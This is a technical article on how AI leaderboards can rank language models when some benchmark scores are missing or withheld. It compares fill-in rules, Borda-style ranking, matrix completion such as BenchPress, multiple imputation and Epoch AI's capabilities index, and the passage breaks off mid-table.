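Averaging over different sets of benchmarks can easily produce such a result. As an invented example, suppose Plus averages 70 on 32 benchmarks and Max averages 71.4 on the same 32, but Max also has results on four much harder ones, where it averages 30. Max's mean over all 36 is then 66.8, which ranks it below Plus only because its average includes the harder four. Max could also rank lower if it lost heavily on the other five shared benchmarks, but its 27 wins out of 32 are a good reason for an operator to check what causes the ranking.

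BenchLM responded by adopting the half-and-half blend, which changed 170 of its 272 stored scores without any new test results. That count doesn't show how far the scores moved or whether the new ones were more accurate. In the four-model example, the blend is one of the two rules that get the top place wrong, because B's strong results elsewhere raise the fill value for a test where B is weak.

Ten days later, BenchLM replaced the fixed fill values with wider uncertainty for models with missing results. This seems better to me, but how well it works depends on how wide the range is. If B's image score could be anything from 0 to 100, its overall score lies between 52.5 and 77.5, which is too wide a range to tell whether A or B is ahead. Limiting B's image score to the range of reported scores, 35 to 60, narrows its overall score to between 61.25 and 67.5, but this excludes B's true overall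 score of 60. A range meant to cover withheld scores has to allow for results worse than any that developers chose to publish.

### What established leaderboards do

HELM, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI mostly avoid the problem of missing benchmarks by running the tests themselves. HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is the oldest of the three and explicitly aimed to fill in missing results. Before HELM, models had results on an average of 17.9% of its core test scenarios, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced it. The HELM team raised this to 96.0%.

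More recent HELM leaderboards report a plain mean score and avoid missing results by restricting which models they include or what they test. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) turned off extended reasoning wherever it was optional and left out any model that couldn't run without it. For its long-context leaderboard, Stanford CRFM used only inputs of up to about 128,000 tokens (word fragments), so that every input would fit every model. It also sampled 100 items per task, which made it cheaper to run every model on every task.

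The long-context results show why a full table matters even if nobody is hiding anything. The table covers 11 models and five tasks, two of which are hard for every model, with no score above 0.18 on one or 0.26 on the other. Amazon Nova Pro comes last with a mean of 0.392. If CRFM had lacked the money to test it on those two tasks, a renormalised average, taken over the other three, would have put it second with 0.583, just behind GPT-4.1 on 0.588. Filling the gaps with the other models' medians would have put it ninth with 0.419. A renormalised average is therefore a poor choice when benchmarks differ a lot in difficulty, unless the operator first puts scores on a common scale, for example by measuring each one against the benchmark's average.

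HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and its *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out adding evaluations to its leaderboards. The existing tables remain usable, but not for ranking newer models.

Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) ranks 43 models on eight benchmarks in finance, coding, law and tax. It averages the benchmarks within each sector, then weights the sectors by their share of the American economy. The formula needs all eight scores, and the published breakdown for the top 15 models has no gaps. For tasks that need images, such as grading pupils' handwritten maths, Vals AI used a separate multimodal index, which it has since archived.

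The Vals figures make it possible to test the simple rules on real scores. GPT-6.2 Astra was eighth in the table of November 25, 2026, with 66.4%. The lower of its two finance scores was 60.7%. Suppose that one score had been missing:

| Rule | Astra's overall score | Place out of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the remaining finance score | 70.3% | 1st |
| Median of the rest of the top 15 | 68.0% | 6th |
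| Lowest score in the rest of the top 15 | 65.9% | 8th |
| Zero | 50.5% | 33rd |

One missing score out of eight could therefore put the same model anywhere from first to 33rd. The renormalised average distorts the ranking so much here because finance counts for more than half of the index and has only two benchmarks, so when one is missing, the other gets the sector's full weight.

Vals AI also avoids missing scores by running only part of an expensive benchmark. For Code Migration, a benchmark of porting software between programming languages, the index uses 50 of the 120 command-line tasks and all 10 tasks in the old business language COBOL. Scores on this subset differ from the full results by 1.4 points on average, and no model moves more than two places. Given the benchmark's weight, that adds an error of about 0.2 points to the index, far less than most of the fill values above would.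 An operator who can't afford a full run would usually do better to run part of the benchmark than to guess the score.

Artificial Analysis likewise runs its own tests and gives fixed weights to the nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. It retries a failed request up to 30 times, has someone review whatever still fails, and doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. If every available provider of a proprietary model blocks a question, the model's score may fall, though the firm considers the effect immaterial. On GDP.pdf, which tests work with long professional documents, a model that can't read images gets only the extracted text, so it receives a score, possibly a low one, where other leaderboards might have an empty cell.

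But every revision of an index creates new gaps. Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, released in October 2026, added three evaluations that account for 40% of its weight, and a model tested only under the previous version has no results on them. These gaps aren't deliberate, but they mainly affect older models. Sebastian Raschka (2026) copies the index into an online gallery of language models. He marks a model without a version 5.0 total as not available, even if it had a total under the earlier version, and lists it last when sorting.

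Raschka also notes that some Artificial Analysis pages show an estimated total while the firm's own evaluation is pending, and the gallery copies those estimates. An estimated total is in effect a fill value for the whole row. If it is based on the developer's published results, it reflects any selection in what the developer chose to publish. A leaderboard operator who shows estimates should therefore explain how they are made and keep them out of the ranking until the operator has run the tests.

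## Predicting missing scores from the scores that exist

The fill rules in the previous section use at most a model's own average and a typical score for the benchmark. The score matrix contains more evidence because results on different benchmarks tend to be correlated. For example, a model that beats its rivals at coding usually beats them at maths too. Some methods use these correlations to estimate a model's rank on a benchmark where it has no score, and others predict the missing score itself.

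### Averaging over compatible rankings

Himmi and colleagues keep only the order of the systems on each benchmark, not their scores. An untested system could belong anywhere in that order, so their method considers every complete ranking that agrees with the known results and gives each one equal weight.

Suppose X beat Y on a benchmark and nobody tested Z. Three complete rankings are compatible with this result. The table shows how many others each system beats in each ranking.

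| System | Z, X, Y | X, Z, Y | X, Y, Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring a system by how many others it beats is a voting method called the Borda count. Himmi and colleagues add up each system's averages over all the benchmarks and rank the systems by the total.

Twenty systems, ten of them untested, have about 670 billion compatible rankings, but a formula removes the need to list them. If n systems took the test, the one in r-th place ranks above any given untested system in a fraction (n + 1 − r)/(n + 1) of the compatible rankings. For X, this fraction is 2/3.

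Under this method, a model with a missing score beats half of the others on average, much as if the gap were filled with the median. In the four-model example, A, B, C and D finish in that order on coding, maths and knowledge, and the known order on images is D, A, C. With B's image score missing, the totals are 10.5 for A, 7.5 for B, 3.25 for C and 2.75 for D. With every score published, they would be 11, 6, 4 and 3. B gains 1.5 points by withholding its score, which isn't enough to overtake A. In general, a developer gains by withholding any result that would put its model in the bottom half on that benchmark, and a strong model loses when a result goes missing by accident.

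### What the robustness tests measured

Himmi and colleagues tested their method on GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, three collections of language tasks. They deleted a random share of the task scores, ranked the systems again, and compared the new ranking with the one from the full data. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Their method's τ was more than 0.1 higher than the τ from averaging the remaining scores. Their method also did better than averaging when they took data with a score for every item and deleted systems' results on whole tasks.

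The Borda ranking also doesn't depend on the units of the scores. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, multiplying some tasks' scores by a constant increasingly disrupted the ranking by mean score but had no effect on the Borda ranking. This is an advantage when a table mixes percentages with, say, response times.

The deletion tests measure stability, though, and a stable ranking can be wrong. They compare each method's ranking from incomplete data with its own ranking from the full data, so a method that sorted systems alphabetically would get a perfect τ of 1. This matters because the two methods often disagree. When Himmi and colleagues compared them on the same incomplete data, the average τ between them was only 0.17 on GLUE, and the methods chose the same top system 10% of the time. A leaderboard operator still has to decide whether to add up ranks or scores.

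Random deletion also makes the scores missing completely at random (MCAR), so these tests can't show what happens when developers withhold bad results. Himmi and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking could mislead if a system does badly on just one task and that result is missing, which is B's situation.

If two systems have been compared z times, the margin of error around one system's estimated share of wins is √(ln(1/δ)/(2z)), where δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is off by more than this in a given direction. With δ at 0.1, a system that wins 60% of its comparisons needs about 115 comparisons before the margin excludes 50%. Few leaderboards have that many benchmarks, so the operator usually needs results for individual items.

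### How BenchPress predicts a score

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict the missing scores themselves, using a method called BenchPress. It is a form of matrix completion, a technique that film services have used to predict how a viewer would rate a film they haven't seen. BenchPress works as follows:

1. Convert each percentage score s to its logit, ln(s/(100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 90% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 90%.
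2. Rescale each benchmark's results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Describe each result as μ + α + β + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. Here μ is the overall mean, α is how far the model's average is above or below it, and β is the same for the benchmark. The model has two further numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the benchmark has two, v₁ and v₂.
4. Find the u and v values that best fit the known scores. With the benchmarks' values fixed, finding the models' values is an ordinary regression, and vice versa. The program alternates between the two until the fit settles, which is why the technique is called alternating least squares. A small penalty on large values keeps it from overreacting when a model has few scores.
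5. Use the formula to predict every empty cell, and convert the predictions back to percentages.

The products in step 3 allow a model to be better at some kinds of benchmark than its average suggests. In the completed table, the main pattern is general ability, which raises scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second pattern separates coding and long documents from competition maths and web search.

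Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two. They also found that two components explained over 90% of the variation in blocks of the table with no missing scores. This second finding is weaker evidence than it sounds because some of the blocks are tiny. One covers only six models, so it could have at most five components.

The method can make a reasonable guess at B's image score and still be far off. On the raw percentage scale, the first three terms predict B's average plus the image benchmark's average minus the overall average, or 70 + 48.3 − 58.1 = 60.3. That would put B in first place. The factors could improve on this by picking up B's resemblance to A, which is two points ahead of B on each of the other three benchmarks. A scored 50 on images, so a good guess for B is 48, which puts B second with an overall score of 64.5.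 But 48 is still 18 points too high, because there is no sign in the 15 published scores that B is bad with images.

### How accurate the predictions are

In their main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the filtered table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 when they used each benchmark's average as the prediction. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

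They also looked for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the rest. The best five they found were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.93 points. They chose the five using the same scores they then predicted, and they warn that the result doesn't show how well the set would work on new data.

In a stricter test on 27 models, BenchPress predicted each model's missing scores using only older models' results and some of the model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score from the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

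Some of that improvement comes from how the error was calculated. Both this test and the five-benchmark test count the scores given to BenchPress as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores. When BenchPress receives ten of them, those ten errors are zero, so the median error, reported as 0.5 points, is the smallest error among the 11 scores it had to predict. The 4.6-point figure from the main test doesn't have this problem and is a better guide.

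For a ranking, the order of the models matters more than the size of the prediction errors. BenchPress put two models in the right order on a benchmark 92.1% of the time when their true scores differed by at least five points. Across all untied pairs, it was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading models are often less than five points apart. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the predictions to pick the top 10% of models on each benchmark, they typically found 72% of the models that belonged there.

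The prediction intervals are also much wider than a reader might expect from the median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimated each prediction's risk from how much different methods disagreed and how much related data the table held. They then scaled the intervals so that 90% of hidden scores would fall inside, which made them about 27 points wide, or 13.5 points either side of the prediction. The fifth of predictions rated safest had a median error of 1.8 points, so an operator could use those and leave the other cells empty.

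### Other methods on the same data

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, got much worse results from an earlier version of the BenchPress table, which had 83 models and 49 benchmarks. The method estimates the correlations between benchmarks and uses them to predict a model's missing scores from the ones it has. Smola evaluates the predictions with R², the share of variation they explain, where 0 means they do no better than each benchmark's average.

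Predictions from five benchmarks, chosen by various rules, had an average R² between −0.30 and 0.12 on the BenchPress table. No rule was significantly better than picking at random. But on a complete table of 5,452 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, five subjects were enough for an R² of 0.92. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) likewise needed only four of the 57 subjects to get above 0.9. Smola attributes the failure on the BenchPress table to its gaps, because too few models have scores on both benchmarks in any pair to estimate the correlations well. For one selection rule, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.76, but the actual R² was −0.09.

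These results don't necessarily contradict those of Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Smola's test models often had scores on only some of the five chosen benchmarks, whereas BenchPress had half of each model's scores. R² also depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can lower it sharply without affecting the median. The wide intervals around BenchPress's predictions suggest that some of them are very bad too.

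*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* compares Smola's predictor, a kernel ridge regression, with the newer MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables with gaps in them. On the same 83-by-49 table, with up to 15 benchmarks revealed, MatrixFormer's root-mean-square error was 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.18 for Smola's predictor. On the complete MMLU table, Smola's predictor was slightly better, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.29 for MatrixFormer. The comparison didn't include BenchPress's method, so it doesn't show which method is best for sparse tables.

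### Why a hidden score differs from a withheld one

All these tests hide published scores and check the predictions against them. A leaderboard needs predictions for scores that were never published, and there are two reasons to expect those predictions to be worse.

A published score hidden to test a prediction method usually has more related data around it than a score that was never published, since published scores cluster on popular models and benchmarks. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many models' scores they revealed on a benchmark, the median error was 5.8 points with five scores and 4.7 with 20. Developers also tend to publish scores on similar benchmarks together. LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects, two tests of factual accuracy, have a correlation of 0.997, so a hidden score on one is easy to predict if the other is still visible. If a model skipped both, the method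 has much less data to use.

The other reason is selection, and more data won't fix it. Suppose the difference between a model's score on a benchmark and the score its other results suggest has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 points. Developers withhold any score more than 5 points below what they expected, which removes about 27% of them. The published scores are then 3.6 points above expectation on average, and the withheld ones are 9.9 points below it. A method fitted to the published scores will therefore predict 3.6 points too high. A hidden-score test will show no bias, because the test scores went through the same selection, but the method's predictions for the withheld scores will be about 13 points too high on average.

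Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied an internet radio service whose listeners could rate any song they heard. They asked listeners to rate ten randomly chosen songs and compared those ratings with the ones the same people had given by choice. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. About 65% of listeners also said that how much they liked a song affected whether they rated it. Marlin and colleagues warn that when the observed data differ from the full data, the error measured in a standard test can be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the true error.

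The MatrixFormer experiments include a similar comparison on 12 ordinary datasets, where the researchers deleted values themselves and so knew the true values. When values were missing completely at random, MatrixFormer's error was 0.69 standard deviations. When the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself, the error was 1.54, even though MatrixFormer had been trained on gaps of this kind. Seven of the eight other methods tested also did worse in the second case.

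Leaderboard operators could copy the radio study by choosing empty cells at random, running those benchmarks and comparing the results with the predictions. Even 50 cells would give a rough estimate of the average bias. Because the sample is random, it would include scores that developers had chosen to withhold. The operator would have to count any cell it couldn't run as still missing, because dropping those cells would reintroduce selection bias.

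### Carrying the uncertainty into the ranking

Filling an empty cell with a single predicted score hides the uncertainty in that prediction. Multiple imputation accounts for this uncertainty by filling the table many times, each time drawing the missing scores at random from their range of plausible values. The leaderboard operator then ranks the models in each completed table and reports how much the rankings vary.

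Suppose B's predicted image score is 48, with a 90% interval of 13.5 points either side, as is typical for BenchPress. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 8.2 points. B needs more than 56 to beat A, so the leaderboard could report that B is probably second but has about a 16% chance of being first. B's overall score would be 64.5, with a 90% interval from 61.1 to 67.9.

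The standard formula for combining m completed copies gives the variance of a model's overall score as

V = W + (1 + 1/m)D,

where W is the average variance within a copy, from ordinary measurement error on the benchmarks, and D is the variance of the overall score between copies. With a single filled-in table there is no D to calculate, so the reported uncertainty is too small. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) applies the same idea to language models' answers, treating the variety among repeated answers as a rough equivalent of D.

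The draws have to reflect two further sources of uncertainty. The fitted pattern is an estimate, so the operator needs to refit it for each copy, for example on a random resample of the models. Errors in one model's predictions can also be correlated, since they all depend on the same few known scores. Suppose a model lacks ten of 20 equally weighted scores and each prediction has a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The standard deviation of its overall score is 1.3 points if the errors are independent, but 4.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Drawing each missing score independently would make the ranking look much more certain than it is.

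Multiple imputation doesn't remove the selection problem either. B's true overall score is 60, which is outside the 90% interval, because the draws are made as if missing scores resembled published ones. The operator can try a less generous assumption by lowering every draw for a score that might have been withheld. Lowering B's image draws by 10 points cuts its chance of first place from 16% to about 1%. The size of the reduction is a judgement, although selection models are designed to estimate it from the data. Publishing the ranking under several reductions would let readers see which places depend on the size chosen.

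### Whether predicted scores belong in a public ranking

The main argument for ranking on predicted scores is that the alternatives are often worse. BenchPress's typical error is less than half the error from replacing each missing score with the benchmark's average. Predictions also let the operator rank a new model before paying to run every test.

A predicted score is calculated from results already in the table, so including it gives those results extra weight without adding new evidence about the model. It is also least reliable when the benchmark would have been most informative, as with B's unexpected weakness on images. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a benchmark can still be useful even if their method can predict its score from others, because running it can show where a model fails and whether it had already seen the test data.

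Predictions also give developers a reason to withhold low scores. BenchPress's code and data are public, so a developer can look up the prediction for its model, run the benchmark privately and publish only if the real score is higher. With a prediction of 48 and a true score of 30, B's developer gains 4.5 points overall by withholding the score. Honest developers whose models beat their predictions gain by publishing, but this doesn't help readers compare them with developers that withheld scores.

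Public leaderboards should therefore show predicted scores and their intervals in a separate column outside the main ranking, like the estimated totals in the previous section. The case for using predicted scores is stronger inside a company, because a team comparing versions of its own model has no reason to hide results from itself.

Predictions are also useful for deciding which tests to run next. In the example, first place depends on whether B scores above 56 on images, so the image test should come next. Even a partial run would help. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats a model's score on the items it has already answered as an estimate of its score on the whole benchmark. If B answered 50 randomly chosen image items and got 15 right, its estimated score would be 30%, with a standard error of about 6.5 points. The prediction of 48 would then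 probably be too high, and A would very likely be the better model.

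## Linking models tested on different benchmarks

Linking estimates one capability figure for each model, without predicting its missing scores. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took the same benchmarks, so a modest score on a hard benchmark can count for more than a good score on an easy one.

### How shared results connect two tests

Suppose model X was tested only on benchmark 1 and scored 62%, while model Y was tested only on benchmark 2 and scored 38%. A renormalised average ranks X first, but linking the benchmarks through a third model can reverse that order. Model Z was tested on both and scored 73% on the first and 27% on the second. On the logit scale that BenchPress uses, Z's scores are 1 and −1, so benchmark 2 appears to be two units harder. X's score is 0.5 and Y's is −0.5. Adding two units to Y's score to adjust for the harder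 benchmark raises it to 1.5, which is one unit above X's and corresponds to an expected score of about 82% on benchmark 1.

This result depends entirely on Z. If Z were unusually bad at benchmark 2 and had scored 12%, that benchmark would look three units harder and Y's lead would double. Using nine shared models instead of one would reduce the random part of this error to a third, but any error from a weakness common to all nine would remain.

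The score matrix can be drawn as a network with a line from each model to every benchmark it has taken. Linking can compare two models only if a chain of these lines connects them. If the network splits into two pieces, adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty in one piece leaves all the expected scores unchanged, so no amount of data within the pieces can show which has the better models.

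The requirement is stricter when benchmarks also differ in how sharply their scores rise with capability, because one piece can then be stretched as well as shifted relative to the other. A single benchmark taken by models from both pieces is enough to determine the stretch and the shift. If the pieces share models instead, they must share at least two that differ in capability.

Having only a few results that link two sets of data is nearly as bad as having none. *Epoch AI*, a web page about the research institute of that name, reports that Anthropic built its own version of the institute's index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from public data, but most of the benchmarks were internal. Because so few results link the two sets, Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

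### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which links several hundred models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. Google DeepMind, which has models on the index, paid for the study and employs two of its five authors. The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)).

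This is the two-parameter item response model from earlier, with a whole benchmark in place of an item. C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%. The slope, α, is how sharply scores rise around that point. It is steeper for benchmarks whose tasks are about equally hard than for those that mix easy and hard tasks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's present scale, but different slopes.

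| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The 2025 study estimated every C, D and α together by least squares, choosing the values that minimised the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores. It added a small penalty on large values (L2 regularisation, strength 0.1) to keep the estimates stable. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The study estimated 253 numbers from these scores, or roughly one for every five scores.

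As with other item response models, the scale has no natural zero, and its unit is arbitrary because doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Changing the anchor benchmark in the 2025 study barely changed the estimates.

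Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit in November 2026, according to the staff page of Alexander Barry, one of the two people who reported the change. The new fit estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, and the index publishes the mean and a 90% interval. The fit also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

The change matters when the table of scores is poorly connected. A penalty on large values makes the program return a single answer even when the network is in two pieces, and the penalty then determines the pieces' relative position. The Bayesian fit uses flat priors for capability and difficulty, so a missing connection should produce a very wide interval.

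### Which scores enter the index

As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the remaining 14, which include MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. All 14 date from 2022 or earlier except Cybench, a cybersecurity test from 2024.

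The index protects against selective reporting mainly by not using developers' reports for the other 45 benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the results they publish, and says its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the effect because they include results whatever the outcome. That is true only if the leaderboard's operator decides which models to test, since a leaderboard that relies on developers to submit their models can still miss bad results. Developers can also cause gaps without withholding a score, as when the ARC Prize Foundation wouldn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data terms.

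The age of the 14 benchmarks also limits the damage. In a least-squares fit, a score's weight in the estimate of C is roughly proportional to (αp(1 − p))², where p is the expected score. A result near 95% has about 4% of the weight of one near 50% on the same benchmark. In the Bayesian fit, the expected noise is smaller near the ends of the scale, which raises that relative weight to roughly a fifth. A leading model that scores close to the maximum on old tests would gain little by hiding one of those scores, but a small or older model could gain more.

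The index also excludes models with too few scores. The 2025 study and the September rules both required at least four. The current rule is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after Epoch AI adjusts them for guessing and benchmark errors. A developer therefore can't reach the top of the index with one or two well-chosen results. It could in principle keep a weak model off the index by publishing too few scores, but only if Epoch AI and the outside leaderboards hadn't tested the model enough to meet the minimum.

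When a model has several results on a benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, the index uses the highest. This removes one reason to withhold results, because a bad result at one setting can't lower the model's score. But it rewards developers for having more settings tested. If four settings are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. The rule combines only results for models with the same name and release date, so a developer can't use it to merge a year of updates into one entry.

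The adjustment for guessing is right for models that answer every question but too harsh on models that abstain, if abstentions count as wrong. On a four-option test, Epoch AI rescales scores so that 25% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100. Of the two earlier models that each knew 60% of the answers, the one that guessed blindly goes from about 70% back to 60%, but the one that abstained drops from 60% to 47%.

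### What a withheld score is worth

This example uses two benchmarks, with slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, and three models that each average 50% across the two. The table shows the results when each developer publishes both scores or only the more flattering one. It leaves out the penalty on large values and treats the difficulties as known.

| Scores on the easier and harder benchmark | C from both | Score published alone | Renormalised average | C from that score |
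|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% and 26.9% | 1.0 | Easier | 73.1% | 1.0 |
| 80.2% and 19.8% | 1.0 | Easier | 80.2% | 1.4 |
| 64.6% and 35.4% | 1.0 | Harder | 35.4% | 1.4 |

The model in the top row does exactly as well on each test as a capability of 1.0 predicts. Hiding its result on the harder test would raise its renormalised average by 23 points. Its estimated capability wouldn't change, because the fit accounts for the remaining test being easier, which is the advantage of linking over a plain average.

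The model in the middle row does worse on the harder benchmark than its score on the easier one would predict. Its 80.2% on the easier benchmark implies a capability of 1.4, while its 19.8% on the harder one implies 0.6. The best fit to both scores is 1.0. If the developer withholds the harder result, the estimate rises to 1.4. Linking adjusts for the harder benchmark's difficulty, but it does not adjust for the model's particular weakness on that benchmark, which the missing score would have revealed.

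A developer gains by withholding a score that is lower than the model's other scores predict, even if it isn't the model's lowest. In the bottom row, the model does better on the harder test than its other result suggests, so its developer gains by publishing 35.4% and withholding 64.6%.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that pace, the 0.4 units gained by hiding one score are equal to about nine months of progress. The result is similar on the current scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on that scale, and were 0.68 or 0.84 units apart in the 2025 study, depending on the version of Sonnet, so 0.4 units is roughly 10 to 12 points. Epoch AI puts recent progress at 14 points a year, which makes the gain equal to eight to ten months of progress.

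Converting capability into months assumes that a step means the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measures of AI progress, argues against this that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do with IQ. The conversion helps in judging whether a gap of 0.4 is large, but it shouldn't be taken as a measurement of how far ahead a model is.

Most models on the index have more than two scores, so hiding one raises their estimate less. Suppose a model has ten equally weighted scores, of which nine imply a capability of 1.4 and one implies 0.6. Its estimate is about 1.32, and withholding the bad result raises it by 0.08 units, or about two points on the present scale. With four scores, the gain would be 0.2 units, or about five points. Even two points can matter at the top of the index, where GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164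 in September 2026.

A model with fewer scores gets a wider interval, but publishing that interval doesn't correct the inflated estimate at its centre. The fit assumes that, given the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. That assumption can hold when a developer skips an old test because its model is far too good for it, since the omission then depends on capability and difficulty. It fails when a developer hides a result for being worse than expected.

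Model B from the first section shows how this can change a ranking. If we fix every slope at 1 and fit the formula to the logits of the published scores, with B's image score missing, B's estimated capability is 0.78 and A's is 0.74. B therefore ranks first, even though A beats it on all four benchmarks. With the image score included, B's estimate falls to 0.45. Estimating the slopes would probably put A back in first place, because the image results have little relation to results on the other three benchmarks, so the image benchmark would get a shallow slope. B would still look much closer to A than it is.

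Withholding also affects models whose developers publish everything. If developers tend to hide results that are worse than expected, the benchmark's estimated difficulty will be too low, and an ordinary score on it will imply less capability than it should. New benchmarks can have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates are somewhat too high for the newest benchmarks, where few models have done well, so a decent score on one may overstate a model's capability.

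The 2025 study checked how much its results depended on the choice of benchmarks by refitting its statistical model 100 times with random benchmarks removed. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the estimates between 0.43 and 0.64. This is reassuring about the trend, but removing random benchmarks for every AI model is quite different from one developer leaving out the tests its own model did badly on.

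### Whether one number can describe capability

Models are good at different things, and Ho and colleagues agree that a single number like the index can't fully describe a model. They say they chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative.

The formula explained 81% of the variation in results on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate how well it predicts, because they measure its fit to the data used to estimate it. Epoch AI also found that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same one (0.79).

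The remaining errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images.

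Later data support the claim about code. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software tests than their overall index scores imply. The gap in maths may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their overall scores.

These comparisons use separate indexes for each domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that they keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimate a model's capability from one domain's results alone. They therefore show what would happen if all the other results were missing:

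| Model, September 2026 | All benchmarks | Maths only | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

If GPT-6 Astra had only its maths results, its score would be four points higher, equivalent to more than three months of progress at the recent pace. If both models had only their software results, they would swap places. Differences between domains are about as large as differences between the leading models, so which results are missing can decide the ranking. This does not imply that anyone is hiding results.

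Some of these residuals may come from how the tests were run. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that standard models of ability treat errors as random once ability is known, while AI systems' scores shift systematically with the wording of questions, the settings and the surrounding prompt. The outside leaderboards in the 2025 study often didn't use the same software setup for every model. A low residual can therefore come from a poor setup instead of a real weakness, although that is less likely when the same pattern appears across several benchmarks and model generations.

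### Using more than one ability

The natural response is to give each model several abilities. With two, the chance of success becomes

σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the test draws on each, and b reflects its difficulty. Jo and Wilson give this formula for single questions, but a linking model can apply it to whole benchmarks. A model could then be strong at coding and weak with images without the fit treating either result as an error.

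Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second ability in the index's data. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it, as one would expect of general capability. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at acting as agents but bad at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

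The second component was only borderline significant compared with what random data would produce. The analysis also had to fill the gaps in the table first, using results from the five most similar models. These estimates follow the patterns in the published scores, so the method could easily miss an ability that shows up mainly in the results developers leave out.

Researchers don't agree on how many abilities underlie language models' results. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors with another from that year that found only one. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They tested how well each structure predicted answers not used to fit it, as measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

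| Structure | AUC on unseen answers |
|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.90 |
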